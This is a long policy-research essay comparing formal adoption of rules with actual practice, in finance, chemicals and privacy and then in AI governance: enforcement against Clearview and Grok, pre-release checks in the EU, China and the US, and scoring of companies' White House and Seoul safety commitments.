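People who trade shares using confidential information about a company have an unfair advantage, and other investors may demand a higher return for the risk of trading with them. That makes it more expensive for companies to raise money by selling shares. Economists call the return investors demand the cost of equity, and they can use it to test whether investors think a ban on insider trading works.

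*The World Price of Insider Trading* (Bhattacharya and Daouk, 2002) covers all 103 countries that had stock markets. Of these, 87 had banned insider trading, but only 38 had ever prosecuted anyone for it. Before 1990, 34 had bans and 9 had prosecuted. After controlling for other influences, the study found that the cost of equity did not change when a country introduced a ban but fell significantly after the first prosecution.

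A single prosecution can't have stopped much insider trading by itself, so investors presumably took it as a sign that the authorities would act. But a country might also start prosecuting when its courts and markets are improving for other reasons, or because foreign investors are already arriving.

*When No Law is Better Than a Good Law* (Bhattacharya and Daouk, 2009) addressed this problem by modelling changes in law and enforcement as possible results of the cost of equity, as well as causes. It found that a ban raised the cost of equity in emerging markets that didn't enforce it, but found no such effect in developed countries.

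The wording of insider trading laws can also be a poor predictor of enforcement. Pakistan clearly banned insider trading but had not enforced the ban by the end of 1998. The American rule does not contain the phrase "insider trading", yet the United States was the first country to enforce a ban.

An unenforced law can do harm because some people obey it anyway. Suppose two traders each earn 3 if neither uses inside information and 1 if both do. If only one does, the cheat earns 4 and the honest trader earns 0. Both cheat and earn 1 when there is no law, and both are honest and earn 3 when the law is enforced. When the law exists but isn't enforced, a conscientious trader stops cheating while the other carries on, and so earns 0 instead of 1. In the full version of the argument, the remaining cheats also gain more from acquiring better information, because they face less competition.

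Something similar could happen with a promise to delay risky AI releases. If only conscientious developers kept it, they would lose customers to less careful rivals, who might then have more money to train the next model. This depends on how much customers value an early release, and a careful developer might instead gain business by being more trustworthy.

Other research suggests that the wording of securities law does matter. Beny's *Insider Trading Laws and Stock Markets Around the World* found that countries with stricter insider-trading laws generally had more accurate share prices and shares that were easier to trade. Bhattacharya and Daouk themselves cite a study by La Porta and colleagues, which found that disclosure rules and private lawsuits helped stock markets while enforcement by public agencies had little effect. Investors may therefore care more about whether somebody can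 act on a breach than about prosecutions in particular.

### "Label" and "serious" adopters

Accounting researchers have studied thousands of companies that adopted the same rules for drawing up their accounts. These rules, the International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) and the older standards they grew out of, leave room for judgement, so two companies can both comply while one gives investors much more useful information.

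Daske, Hail and colleagues (2013), in *Adopting a Label*, separated companies that had changed their reporting from those that had adopted the standards mostly in name. They compared each company before and after it switched, using three indicators:

- Its incentives to be open with investors, which they inferred from features such as its size, profitability and foreign sales.
- Its reporting behaviour, which they inferred from the gap between its reported earnings and its cash flow.
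- The number of financial analysts following it.

The researchers classed companies that improved more than usual on an indicator as "serious" adopters, and the rest as "label" adopters. They then looked at the cost of capital and at liquidity, meaning how easily investors could trade the shares without moving the price. Companies that adopted the standards voluntarily often showed no average change in either. But serious adopters gained liquidity and had a lower cost of capital, while label adopters did not. The results were similar for companies that had to adopt IFRS by law.

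This does not prove that serious adoption caused the benefits. The researchers treated changes such as growth and expansion abroad as signs of seriousness, but a company making those changes will attract investors whatever accounting standards it uses. The researchers concluded that the benefits partly reflected these wider changes in a company's incentives and strategy. An investor would have learned little about a company from adoption alone, and more from what else had changed there.

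The European Union required most listed companies to use International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) from 2005, and shares in some countries became easier to trade afterwards. *Mandatory IFRS reporting and changes in enforcement* (2013), by Christensen, Hail and Leuz, found that the gains in Europe were limited to Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom, which had all strengthened their enforcement of financial reporting at about the time they adopted IFRS. Countries that adopted IFRS without strengthening enforcement saw little benefit, even if they had strong legal systems.

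They also looked at companies that faced stricter enforcement but didn't switch to IFRS at the same time. Liquidity improved by a similar amount for these companies, which makes it much less likely that the new standards alone explain the gains. But five countries is a small sample, and governments that strengthened enforcement may have made other reforms too. The researchers attributed the gains either to enforcement or to unobserved factors that accompanied it.

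A similar test may become possible for AI. If several countries have the same duty to evaluate models, but only some start inspecting developers, researchers could compare what happens in each. They would still have to decide what to measure in place of liquidity.

### Laws against money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, rates countries separately on technical compliance and effectiveness. Assessors rate technical compliance by checking a country's laws and institutions against 40 recommendations. They rate effectiveness by judging how well the country achieves 11 outcomes, such as preventing criminals from hiding behind companies.

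The FATF's April 2022 *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* rated 76 percent of countries as satisfactory on laws and regulations, up from 36 percent in 2012. But 97 percent of the 120 countries assessed had low or moderate effectiveness in getting banks and other businesses to prevent money laundering. On company ownership, 52 percent had the necessary laws, but only 9 percent met the effectiveness requirements.

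The written rules had clearly converged more than the practice, though the gap is partly due to how the FATF rates countries. A country that passes a missing law can usually get its technical rating raised within a few years, but it must wait for its next full evaluation to improve its effectiveness rating, so the effectiveness figures are older on average.

The effectiveness ratings also rest on judgement, because nobody knows how much money criminals launder. Ronald Pol argued in *Anti-money laundering effectiveness* (2018) that many of the FATF's "outcomes" are really activities, such as supervising banks or investigating cases. A country could therefore earn a good effectiveness rating without reducing crime, which would be means-ends decoupling.

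Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2012) tested practice more directly in *Global Shell Games*. Posing as consultants, they sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms in 182 countries, asking for help setting up a company. Under international standards, such firms should establish who their customers are. Of the firms that replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for none at all.

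Firms in tax havens were more likely to follow the rules than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain, which had helped to write them. One likely reason is that tax havens had spent years under threat of international blacklisting. Firms were no more likely to comply when an email told them about the rules, even if it also mentioned penalties. Firms may doubt a penalty that a stranger mentions in an email, so this result doesn't show that real enforcement would fail.

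The experiment measures only how firms answer a first email, and some might have asked for documents later. Still, it is better evidence of practice than a government's description of its own system. Researchers could test some AI commitments in the same way, for example by posing as customers and asking a chatbot for help that its developer has promised it will refuse. They could not use this method to check how carefully a developer tests its models before release.

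### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is probably the closest parallel to voluntary AI commitments. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, chemical companies lost public trust and feared tougher regulation. In 1989 the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members pledged to improve their health, safety and environmental performance, but the association did not require outside certification or set explicit penalties for falling short.

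King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the pollution of members and non-members. American factories must report their releases of listed chemicals to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory, whether or not they belong to the association. King and Lenox used these reports for 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry.

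Members polluted more than similar non-members, and they improved more slowly after the programme began, even though they had more room to improve. King and Lenox concluded that companies could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work, and that self-regulation was hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

Members may have differed from non-members in ways the researchers couldn't observe. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, which covers 1988 to 2001. They estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent relative to comparable plants. Plants report their own emissions, often from estimates, so some of the difference could be due to members reporting more honestly.

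In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), the same two researchers estimated that participation in the programme reduced the likelihood of accidents by almost 70 percent. Joining was therefore associated with more pollution but fewer accidents. A plausible explanation is that an explosion can kill a company's own workers and destroy its equipment, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

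If this explanation is right, AI developers should be quicker to keep promises when doing so also protects the developers. A company loses a great deal of money if thieves copy its most valuable model, so we might expect it to take security seriously with or without a pledge. It has less to lose if someone uses its model to harm strangers and nobody can trace the harm back to the company. A single score for compliance with the commitments would hide this difference.

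### Similar privacy practices under different laws

Privacy researchers found that companies can behave alike even when their countries' laws differ. *Privacy on the Ground* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2015) reports on interviews with corporate privacy officers, regulators and others in the United States, Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom. At the time, the four European countries had privacy laws based on the same 1995 EU directive. The United States had no general privacy law, only rules for particular sectors and a federal agency that could act against unfair or deceptive business practices.

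Bamberger and Mulligan found that companies' privacy practices were most alike in Germany and the United States, although the laws on the books suggest that German companies would resemble French and Spanish ones and that American companies would be the exception. In both Germany and the United States, leading companies had senior privacy officers who helped set strategy, and staff in individual business units who could raise privacy problems during product design. In France and Spain, privacy work more often meant completing the paperwork that regulators required.

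Bamberger and Mulligan attributed the similarity partly to regulators who set broad goals and left companies to work out how to meet them. Companies were therefore unsure what would satisfy a regulator and needed experts with some authority. Others also put pressure on companies. American states required companies to tell customers about data breaches, which made failures public. In Germany, works councils, which represent employees inside companies, had a say in how employers used data about staff.

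However, the researchers focused on companies with a reputation for leadership in privacy, so their findings may not apply to typical companies. Privacy officers also have reason to believe that their work matters. Waldman, who interviewed engineers as well, thinks privacy officers have little say over products. Two companies with similar privacy departments may also collect different amounts of data.

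The comparison is still evidence against using shared text to measure shared practice. Germany's practices were similar to those of the United States, despite different laws, and unlike those of France, which had similar laws. An AI developer in a country with no AI law may likewise behave much like one in the EU if both hire from the same profession and answer to the same customers.

### What predicted practice?

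| Case | Signing or adopting the rule | Enforcement | Reporting incentives | Domestic or outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights treaties | Disputed; the answer depends on how researchers measure abuse | Usually weak; governments that tortured most avoided the complaints procedure | Not tested | Links to international organisations, and mobilisation in changing regimes, went with better practice |
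| Insider trading | No benefit in the main study; possible harm in emerging markets | First prosecution went with a lower cost of equity | Not tested | Not tested |
| Accounting standards | Little average benefit | Gains in Europe limited to five countries that strengthened it | Companies whose incentives improved gained most | More analysts went with larger gains |
| Money laundering | Laws improved far more than effectiveness | Telling firms about penalties made no difference; real penalties not tested | Not tested | Threat of blacklisting may explain better compliance in tax havens |
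| Responsible Care | More pollution but fewer accidents | No explicit sanctions to test | Not tested; companies' own losses may explain the fall in accidents | Not tested |
| Privacy | Similar laws did not ensure similar practices | Broad powers for regulators seemed to help | Disclosure of data breaches seemed to help | Works councils and publicity seemed to help |

Adoption predicted practice to some extent in several of these cases, but sometimes it predicted worse practice. Chemical companies that belonged to Responsible Care, for example, tended to pollute more. The best evidence for enforcement comes from the financial cases, where researchers could observe when it began. The evidence for pressure from citizens, employees and customers is more mixed, since it relies more on interviews and case studies.

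These six cases are only a small selection. Hoffman and colleagues reviewed treaties more broadly and also found that they often fell short of their aims outside trade and finance. They identified enforcement as the main feature that negotiators could change to make treaties work better, according to *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*.

Voluntary codes can also remain ineffective for years. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* draws on interviews in four rich countries about a code on recruiting health workers from abroad. Four years after the code was adopted, most interviewees said it had led to no significant change in policy or regulation. Others had said much the same after eleven months.

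### Where the comparisons with AI are weak

AI differs most from these fields in having no agreed measure of outcomes. Economists can observe the cost of equity, and chemical factories have to report their emissions whether or not they have signed anything. Human rights researchers disagree about how to interpret their ratings, but they have comparable ratings for most countries over several decades. To create such a measure for AI, we would need to decide how to weigh a chatbot that gives bad medical advice against an agent that breaks into another company's computers. The most severe harms that developers promise to prevent may also be so rare that a careless company has a clean record for years.

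AI also changes much faster than the other subjects. A kilogram of a toxic chemical was as poisonous in 1996 as in 1987, so King and Lenox could compare emissions across the decade. A safety test that was thorough for a model in 2024 may be inadequate for its successor in 2026. A developer could run the same tests each year while its safety practice got worse relative to the risks.

There are also far fewer frontier developers than countries, listed companies or chemical plants. Hathaway studied 166 countries, and King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities. With only a dozen or two developers, a change of leadership at one company can alter the average, and researchers are unlikely to be able to control for size, wealth and location at once.

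The insider-trading and accounting studies also depend on investors who lose money when they trust the wrong company. These investors have a reason to find out whether a rule is working, and share prices reflect their opinions. Many people whom an AI system could harm are neither investors nor customers, so a developer's share price may barely respond to the risks to them. Many leading developers have also spent years as private companies, with no public share price to study.

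Money-laundering rules are backed by long-established country evaluations, and the FATF can publicly list countries that fall short, which may make foreign banks more reluctant to deal with them. AI principles have no equivalent. A weak link between written commitments and practice under the FATF might therefore be even weaker for AI, unless the small number of AI developers makes them easier to monitor.

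Human rights treaties bind governments, which don't face commercial competition. An AI company that delays a release can lose customers and staff to its competitors, so it may be harder for one to keep a costly promise alone. But its employees can resign and take their skills to a rival, which gives them leverage that few citizens have over a repressive state.

Privacy officers had years to establish a profession before Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed them, and much of their work was similar from one company to the next. People who test advanced models for severe risks are still working out which tests are useful. If developers have similar practices today, that may be because they share the same inadequate methods.

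## Do governments with the same AI principles enforce them alike?

We can compare enforcement fairly only when several governments faced the same conduct, as they did with Clearview AI and Grok. Clearview AI, an American company, sells police forces a search engine for faces. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made sexualised images of real people for users of the social network X in early 2026. Most of the governments that responded endorse the OECD's AI principles, and Indonesia and Malaysia, which acted on Grok, had adopted UNESCO's recommendation.

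### Why totals of fines mislead

A regulator's total fines depend on the number and size of the offenders and on the maximum fine the law allows. A country that issues no fines could have an idle regulator or unusually careful companies. The total also includes unpaid fines.

French, Italian, Greek and Dutch authorities have together fined Clearview about €96 million. In 2022, Clearview settled an Illinois lawsuit without a fine by agreeing not to sell its main database to most private businesses across the United States. That settlement restricted Clearview's business, and there is little sign that the European fines did, even though a ranking by fines would put the Europeans far ahead.

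Because the regulators all dealt with the same product, any difference in results can't be due to one of them facing a worse offender. But their situations still differed, since Clearview had clients in some countries and only held photographs of residents in others.

### Clearview's database of faces

Clearview's software copies photographs of people from public websites, turns each face into a set of numbers and stores the results indefinitely. A police officer can upload a picture and get back matching photographs with links to the pages they came from. The Court of Appeal for British Columbia noted in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026) that the software collects faces regardless of where people are. By 2023 the software had gathered 30 billion images.

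| Authority | Legal basis | First order or penalty | Remedy | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's privacy regulator | Privacy Act | October 2021 | Stop collecting Australians' faces and destroy those held | A tribunal confirmed a breach in 2023; the regulator stopped pursuing the case in 2024 |
| British Columbia's privacy commissioner | Provincial privacy law | December 2021 | Stop serving local clients; make "best efforts" to stop collecting and to delete | Two courts upheld the order; Clearview applied to appeal to Canada's Supreme Court |
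| Illinois court, in a private lawsuit | Biometric privacy law | May 2022 | No sales of the main database to most private businesses in the US | Clearview agreed to the terms |
| UK Information Commissioner | UK data protection law | May 2022 | £7.5 million fine; enforcement notice | Courts still deciding whether the law applies |
| French privacy authority (CNIL) | GDPR | October 2022 | €20 million fine; stop collecting and delete | No proof of compliance; a further €5.2 million penalty |

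Regulators in Australia, Canada, Britain and France all decided that Clearview had broken privacy law, mainly because it collected images of people's faces without consent or another legal ground, but they had much less success in making it stop.

The CNIL gave Clearview two months to comply and prove it. The EDPB's *Facial recognition*, a notice from the board that coordinates EU privacy authorities, records that the company sent no proof of compliance, so the CNIL imposed a further penalty of €5.2 million in April 2023. That equals 52 days at the €100,000 a day the CNIL had threatened for delay. SecurityWeek reported at the time that Clearview hadn't paid the original fine. In *60 miliard tváří*, Vlačihová sees the case as a test of Europe's tools for enforcing privacy rights and thinks it is going badly so far.

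In the UK, more than four years of legal argument have barely addressed whether Clearview's conduct was lawful. Biometric Update's *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI, clarifies GDPR scope* explains that a tribunal exempted the company in 2023 because it worked exclusively for foreign governments. A higher tribunal interpreted the same regulation the opposite way and reversed that decision in October 2025, according to *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), an announcement by the Information Commissioner's Office.

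Clearview appealed again, and the Court of Appeal heard the case in October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes the issues, drawing on a court filing by Privacy International, a campaign group that opposes Clearview. The judges have to decide whether Clearview itself monitors the behaviour of people in the UK. If it doesn't, they must decide whether its work is closely enough related to monitoring by its clients, and whether serving foreign states takes that work outside UK law. There was no news of a judgment by early December.

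A Canadian case comes close to an experiment. When British Columbia's commissioner was considering what to order, Clearview had already agreed, in litigation in Illinois, to take steps to stop collecting images of Illinois residents' faces and to block searches of those it held. According to the judgment, when the commissioner asked about these measures, Clearview replied that it couldn't do anything similar for people in British Columbia, but did not say why.

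The technical problem looks much the same in Illinois and British Columbia, because Clearview has to work out who lives in each place. The difference is more likely due to enforcement, since an Illinois court can enforce its judgments against an American company far more easily than a Canadian commissioner can. The Court of Appeal ruled in February 2026 that British Columbia's law applies even though Clearview left the Canadian market in 2020. Clearview applied to appeal in April, and the Supreme Court of Canada's docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026) showed no decision in early June. Torys' *BC court requires Clearview AI’s facial recognition software to comply* (2025) mentions that Clearview hopes to return eventually, which may still give Canada some leverage.

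Australia's regulator won the main argument before a tribunal but announced in August 2024 that the case did not justify spending more resources. Its order remains in force, but the regulator has stopped checking whether Clearview complies.

American enforcement has depended heavily on private plaintiffs, because the Illinois law lets individuals sue, but that route is uncertain too. In July 2026, a federal appeals court threw out the settlement of a separate class action, which would have given the plaintiffs a share in Clearview's value instead of immediate cash. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reports that the judges wanted a representative of the nationwide class to have agreed to a deal with such "meager" benefits. The federal government is also a customer. Cushing and Masnick's website Techdirt says the immigration agency ICE spends money on Clearview's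 services.

### Sexualised images from Grok

From late 2025, X users could post a photograph of a real person and ask Grok to undress them. In a sample that the research group AI Forensics collected between 25 December and 1 January, 53 percent of the images showed people in "minimal attire", Computer Weekly reported. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate that Grok produced at least 23,000 sexualised images of children. Few kinds of content are so widely illegal, so disagreement over principles can explain little of how governments responded.

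| Authority | Legal basis | Speed | Remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Rules on online content | Blocked Grok on 10 January | Temporary block | Lifted about three weeks later, with conditions |
| Malaysia | Communications law | Restriction in force by 12 January | Temporary block | Lifted later that month, after X gave assurances |
| UK: Ofcom | Online Safety Act | Contacted X on 5 January; opened an investigation on 12 January | Possible fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, or a court order to block X | Ofcom was still publishing updates in October |
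| California's attorney general | State laws on sexual images and unfair business practices | Opened an investigation on 14 January; sent a demand on 16 January | Demand to stop, backed by the threat of a lawsuit | xAI had announced limits on the tool two days before the demand |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Opened an investigation on 26 January | Possible fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover | No decision by 3 December |

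Every authority in the table took some formal step within the month, far faster than anything in the Clearview case. The harm was easy to see, and X had a business in each of these places. Mann (2026) reports in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* that Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, gave X four days to respond to its first letter.

X restricted the tool before any of the slower investigations had finished. According to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*, X limited image tools in the Grok account to paying subscribers and said it would use people's location to stop them from generating such images in countries where the images are illegal. The product would therefore vary with national law, as Christoph's argument about dividing compliance by market would predict. A woman in a country without a suitable law might get less protection,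 even though her government had endorsed the same principles.

It is hard to say which authority deserves the credit, because Indonesia, Malaysia, Ofcom and California all acted within about a week of one another, amid worldwide press coverage. Indonesia and Malaysia took the bluntest measure, blocking Grok, and got assurances fastest. But a block requires much less evidence than a fine that must survive an appeal, and it also cut off people who were using Grok for other things.

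Ofcom (2026) welcomed X's changes on 15 January but kept its investigation open to find out what had gone wrong. According to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*, the next step was to send X a provisional decision. Ofcom's 14 October update (2026) still listed the Grok investigation among its current business.

The Commission may take longer still. It opened a case against Meta over scam advertisements in April 2024 and published preliminary findings on 3 December 2026 (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). If the Grok case moved at the same pace, preliminary findings would arrive in the second half of 2028. It might go faster, since investigators should find it easier to show that images of abused children are illegal than that Meta did too little about scams.

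### What officials check

The Clearview and Grok cases began with harm that outsiders could see. Governments also try to catch dangerous models before anyone gets hurt, but they differ in what they look for.

In the EU, officials start with documents. Companies that signed the code of practice send the AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each new model that poses systemic risk. The office can ask any provider for more information. It can also evaluate a model itself if the documents don't show whether the company is complying, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It can hire outside experts to do the evaluation and demand access to the model's source code. If it finds a serious problem, it can require the company to restrict or withdraw the model.

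The Digital Services Act also relies on companies' own risk reports, and it shows how this approach can go wrong. Vergnolle examined X's first three annual reports and found that none assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have covered Grok, either as part of its own service or as a related system. The Commission eventually criticised Meta for assessing a known risk poorly, but the risk had remained largely unchanged through four annual reports.

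Chinese officials test chatbots that could influence public opinion before the public can use them. Since August 2023, companies offering these chatbots have had to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities. A technical standard sets out how to test for 31 risks. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and when testers put 1,000 of them to the model, at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. In further tests, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. Provincial officials then try the model themselves before passing the application to the national regulator.

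These requirements are much more definite than anything in the EU's rules, and a company that fails can't lawfully launch. But they allow 100 unacceptable answers in every 1,000. The 31 risks mostly concern what a chatbot says, including whether it challenges the political system. A model could pass without anyone checking thoroughly whether it can carry out a cyberattack, which is one of the severe risks that European officials are supposed to ask about. So a Chinese approval and an EU model report are evidence of quite different things, even if both governments would call them safety checks.

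The United States has no general federal statute requiring developers to test a model before release. Federal officials instead rely on broader powers, such as the Federal Trade Commission's authority to act against companies that deceive their customers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests leading models for national security risks under voluntary agreements with developers. Its staff may therefore learn more about a model than their European counterparts do, but they depend on the company's cooperation.

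State officials tend to act after someone has been harmed or a company has broken a commitment. California's attorney general used existing laws against Grok, has sued OpenAI, and enforces SB 53, which holds developers to their own frameworks. With this approach, officials don't have to guess in advance which tests will matter, but it works least well for harms too severe to learn from afterwards.

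### Why the results differed

Governments might enforce the same principles differently because their laws differ, or because some regulators have more staff and expertise, more power over the company, or more willingness to act. These explanations overlap, but the cases help to separate them.

Different laws explain part of the pattern. Illinois residents could sue Clearview because their state had an unusually strong law on biometric data, and X's location blocking depended on what each country had banned. But governments can also act differently under the same law. In March 2023, Italy's privacy authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for about four weeks while it improved its privacy information and age checks. ChatGPT stayed available in the rest of the EU, where the GDPR also applied. The Italian regulator's willingness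 to act first seems to explain this difference better than the text of the law does.

A government's power over the company is the explanation that fits the evidence best. Clearview accepted restrictions in Illinois that it said it couldn't adopt for British Columbia, and it ignored the French authority, which had no local business to threaten. By contrast, X, which earns money in Europe, proposed fixes after the Commission fined it €120 million in late 2025 over misleading blue checkmarks and other breaches. The EU accepted the fixes in July 2026, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026), while X was also asking a court to annul the fine.

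The burden of complying may also explain the contrast between X and Clearview. Changing how a website labels its users takes little work, but *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports Clearview's argument that a deletion order could end its business. Burden is a less convincing explanation for the difference between Illinois and British Columbia, where the company faced similar work, though this comparison is imperfect because Clearview negotiated the Illinois terms, while British Columbia imposed its order.

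There is less evidence that regulators' capacity decided these cases. Several privacy regulators investigated Clearview competently and reached a decision, and more investigators would not have collected the French fine. Capacity may explain some of the delays, and Australia's regulator cited its limited resources. Capacity should matter much more for frontier models. Anyone could see what Grok was producing, but few people have the expertise to judge whether a developer has tested properly for severe risks, and the EU's evaluation unit is small.

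Political will is the hardest explanation to test, because we can always cite it when a government does less than we expected, but there is some direct evidence. Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, report that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X's challenge to its EU fine. A government that helps a company resist foreign regulators, or buys its services, probably won't be eager to enforce rules against it. American pressure hasn't stopped the Commission, which announced its findings against Meta ten weeks later. We will know more about its resolve when it decides the Grok case.

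In these cases, enforcement seems to have depended mainly on the regulator's power over the company, and partly on law and political will. But these are famous cases involving defiant companies. The wording of the law and the quality of a regulator's advice might matter more when a company wants to comply. Most frontier developers sell to European customers, so they are closer to X's position than to Clearview's. The AI Office therefore has a better chance of changing their behaviour than the CNIL had with Clearview, provided it can tell what they are doing.

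### Where regulators work together

Governments can agree that a company broke the law even when they impose different remedies. Four Canadian regulators investigated Clearview jointly and found violations under all four of their laws. The British and Australian regulators also began a joint investigation of Clearview in 2020. They shared evidence and each found a breach, but they decided separately what to do about it. The UK imposed a fine, which the Australian regulator had no power to do by itself.

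After the ChatGPT ban, Europe's privacy authorities set up a task force to share information and coordinate action on the chatbot. Such arrangements can make a country less likely to act alone, but they can't make others act sooner.

The rules on sexualised images are also becoming more alike. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. The EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in December, and a US federal law already required platforms to remove intimate images shared without consent, including AI-generated ones. Vergnolle wonders whether new provisions are the best answer when Europe could enforce its existing ones more vigorously. A clear ban could still help, because a regulator would no longer have to show that a company had managed its risks badly.

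National AI institutes have gone furthest in sharing methods. The British and American institutes jointly tested versions of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's o1 before their release in 2024. That year, governments including Japan, Kenya and Singapore also formed an international network of institutes. In the network's first trial, British, American and Singaporean testers tested the same open model and found that small differences in how they ran a test could change the result. If governments can fix that problem, they will at least agree on what a model is capable of. Most of the institutes have no power to stop a release, but the EU's AI Office, which belongs to the network, could use shared results to demand changes from a developer.

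## Do AI companies that made the same commitments act alike?

No one is responsible for checking most voluntary commitments, but researchers have scored AI companies on many of the subjects the commitments cover. Scores differed widely among companies that had signed the same text.

### The White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that made the 2023 commitments. Seven signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. The eight commitments included red-teaming and protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

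The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taking the wording of each from the White House text. A company got a point only if what it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent.

Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps market them. But only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered all the risks named in the commitment, and only those two had agreements to share non-public information with the government. No company received credit for helping citizens understand the technology.

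Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17 percent, according to the paper's summary. (The body of the paper gives 22.9 percent, but this can't be right. No company scored above 66.7 percent, so with eleven zeros the average could be at most 20.8 percent.) Companies did best on watermarking, with an average of 92 percent. That average overstates their performance, because half of them made no audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark.

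These scores measure only what companies disclosed. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a company could fulfill the other seven privately and still score zero on them. It might have good reasons for secrecy, especially about how it protects its model weights. Wang and colleagues respond that each indicator on weight security was met by at least one company, so the others could probably reveal more without helping thieves.

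The scores can also be too generous. The researchers gave credit for a constructive step even if the company's other actions undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Two of the researchers separately scored every company using the same documents and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 76 percent. Since they awarded about half of the points, they would have agreed about half the time by chance. They attributed much of the disagreement to vague commitments, such as the promise to "empower" trust and safety teams. A company's own managers may also disagree about whether it has kept a promise.

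The study also has no scores from before the companies signed, so it can't show whether signing changed anything. The order in which they signed suggests a selection effect. The first seven companies averaged 69 percent, the next eight averaged 45 percent, and Apple came last. Both of the larger groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. The researchers suspect that the commitments already suited the early signers' businesses better.

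Scores differed even more clearly by membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers. Its six members took the top six places and averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other companies. Membership helped companies to earn one of the 30 available points, for sharing information about risks, but that point can explain only 3 percentage points of the 34-point gap.

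Some of the gap reflects differences in what the companies do. Wang and colleagues accept that it makes little sense to ask a company that largely doesn't develop models to protect its model weights. The same promise can therefore require very different amounts of work from different signatories.

### Who published a framework after Seoul

The main promise in the Seoul commitments is easier to check, because we only need to see whether a company has published a safety framework. The commitments had 16 original signatories, and the UK and Republic of Korea governments last added more in February 2025, bringing the total to 20.

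In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 12 companies that had published a framework. Six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). The other two are borderline. IBM summarised its existing AI governance without explaining how it would manage severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

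Researchers therefore disagree on how many companies broke the promise. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the 20, including all three Chinese signatories. A count that leaves out IBM and Samsung gives six. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Z.ai still had not published a framework, more than a year after the deadline.

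So between 60 and 70 percent of the signatories did what was probably the easiest part of the commitment. The six that published nothing come from China, France, the United Arab Emirates and the United States, so the problem isn't confined to one country. A signatory that no longer trains frontier models would have less reason to write a framework, but that doesn't excuse Mistral or Z.ai, which the institute still counts among the leading developers.

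### What the frameworks contain

Companies published different sorts of frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers work for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, then took a weighted average.

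Eight of the 12 companies had also made the White House commitments, so we can compare their scores.

| Company | Framework score | White House score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% |
| G42 | 24% | Did not sign |
| Meta | 21% | 67% |
| Google | 20% | 77% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% |
| Amazon | 18% | 67% |
| xAI | 16% | Did not sign |
| Nvidia | 16% | 50% |
| Magic | 11% | Did not sign |
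| Naver | 10% | Did not sign |
| Cohere | 8% | 43% |

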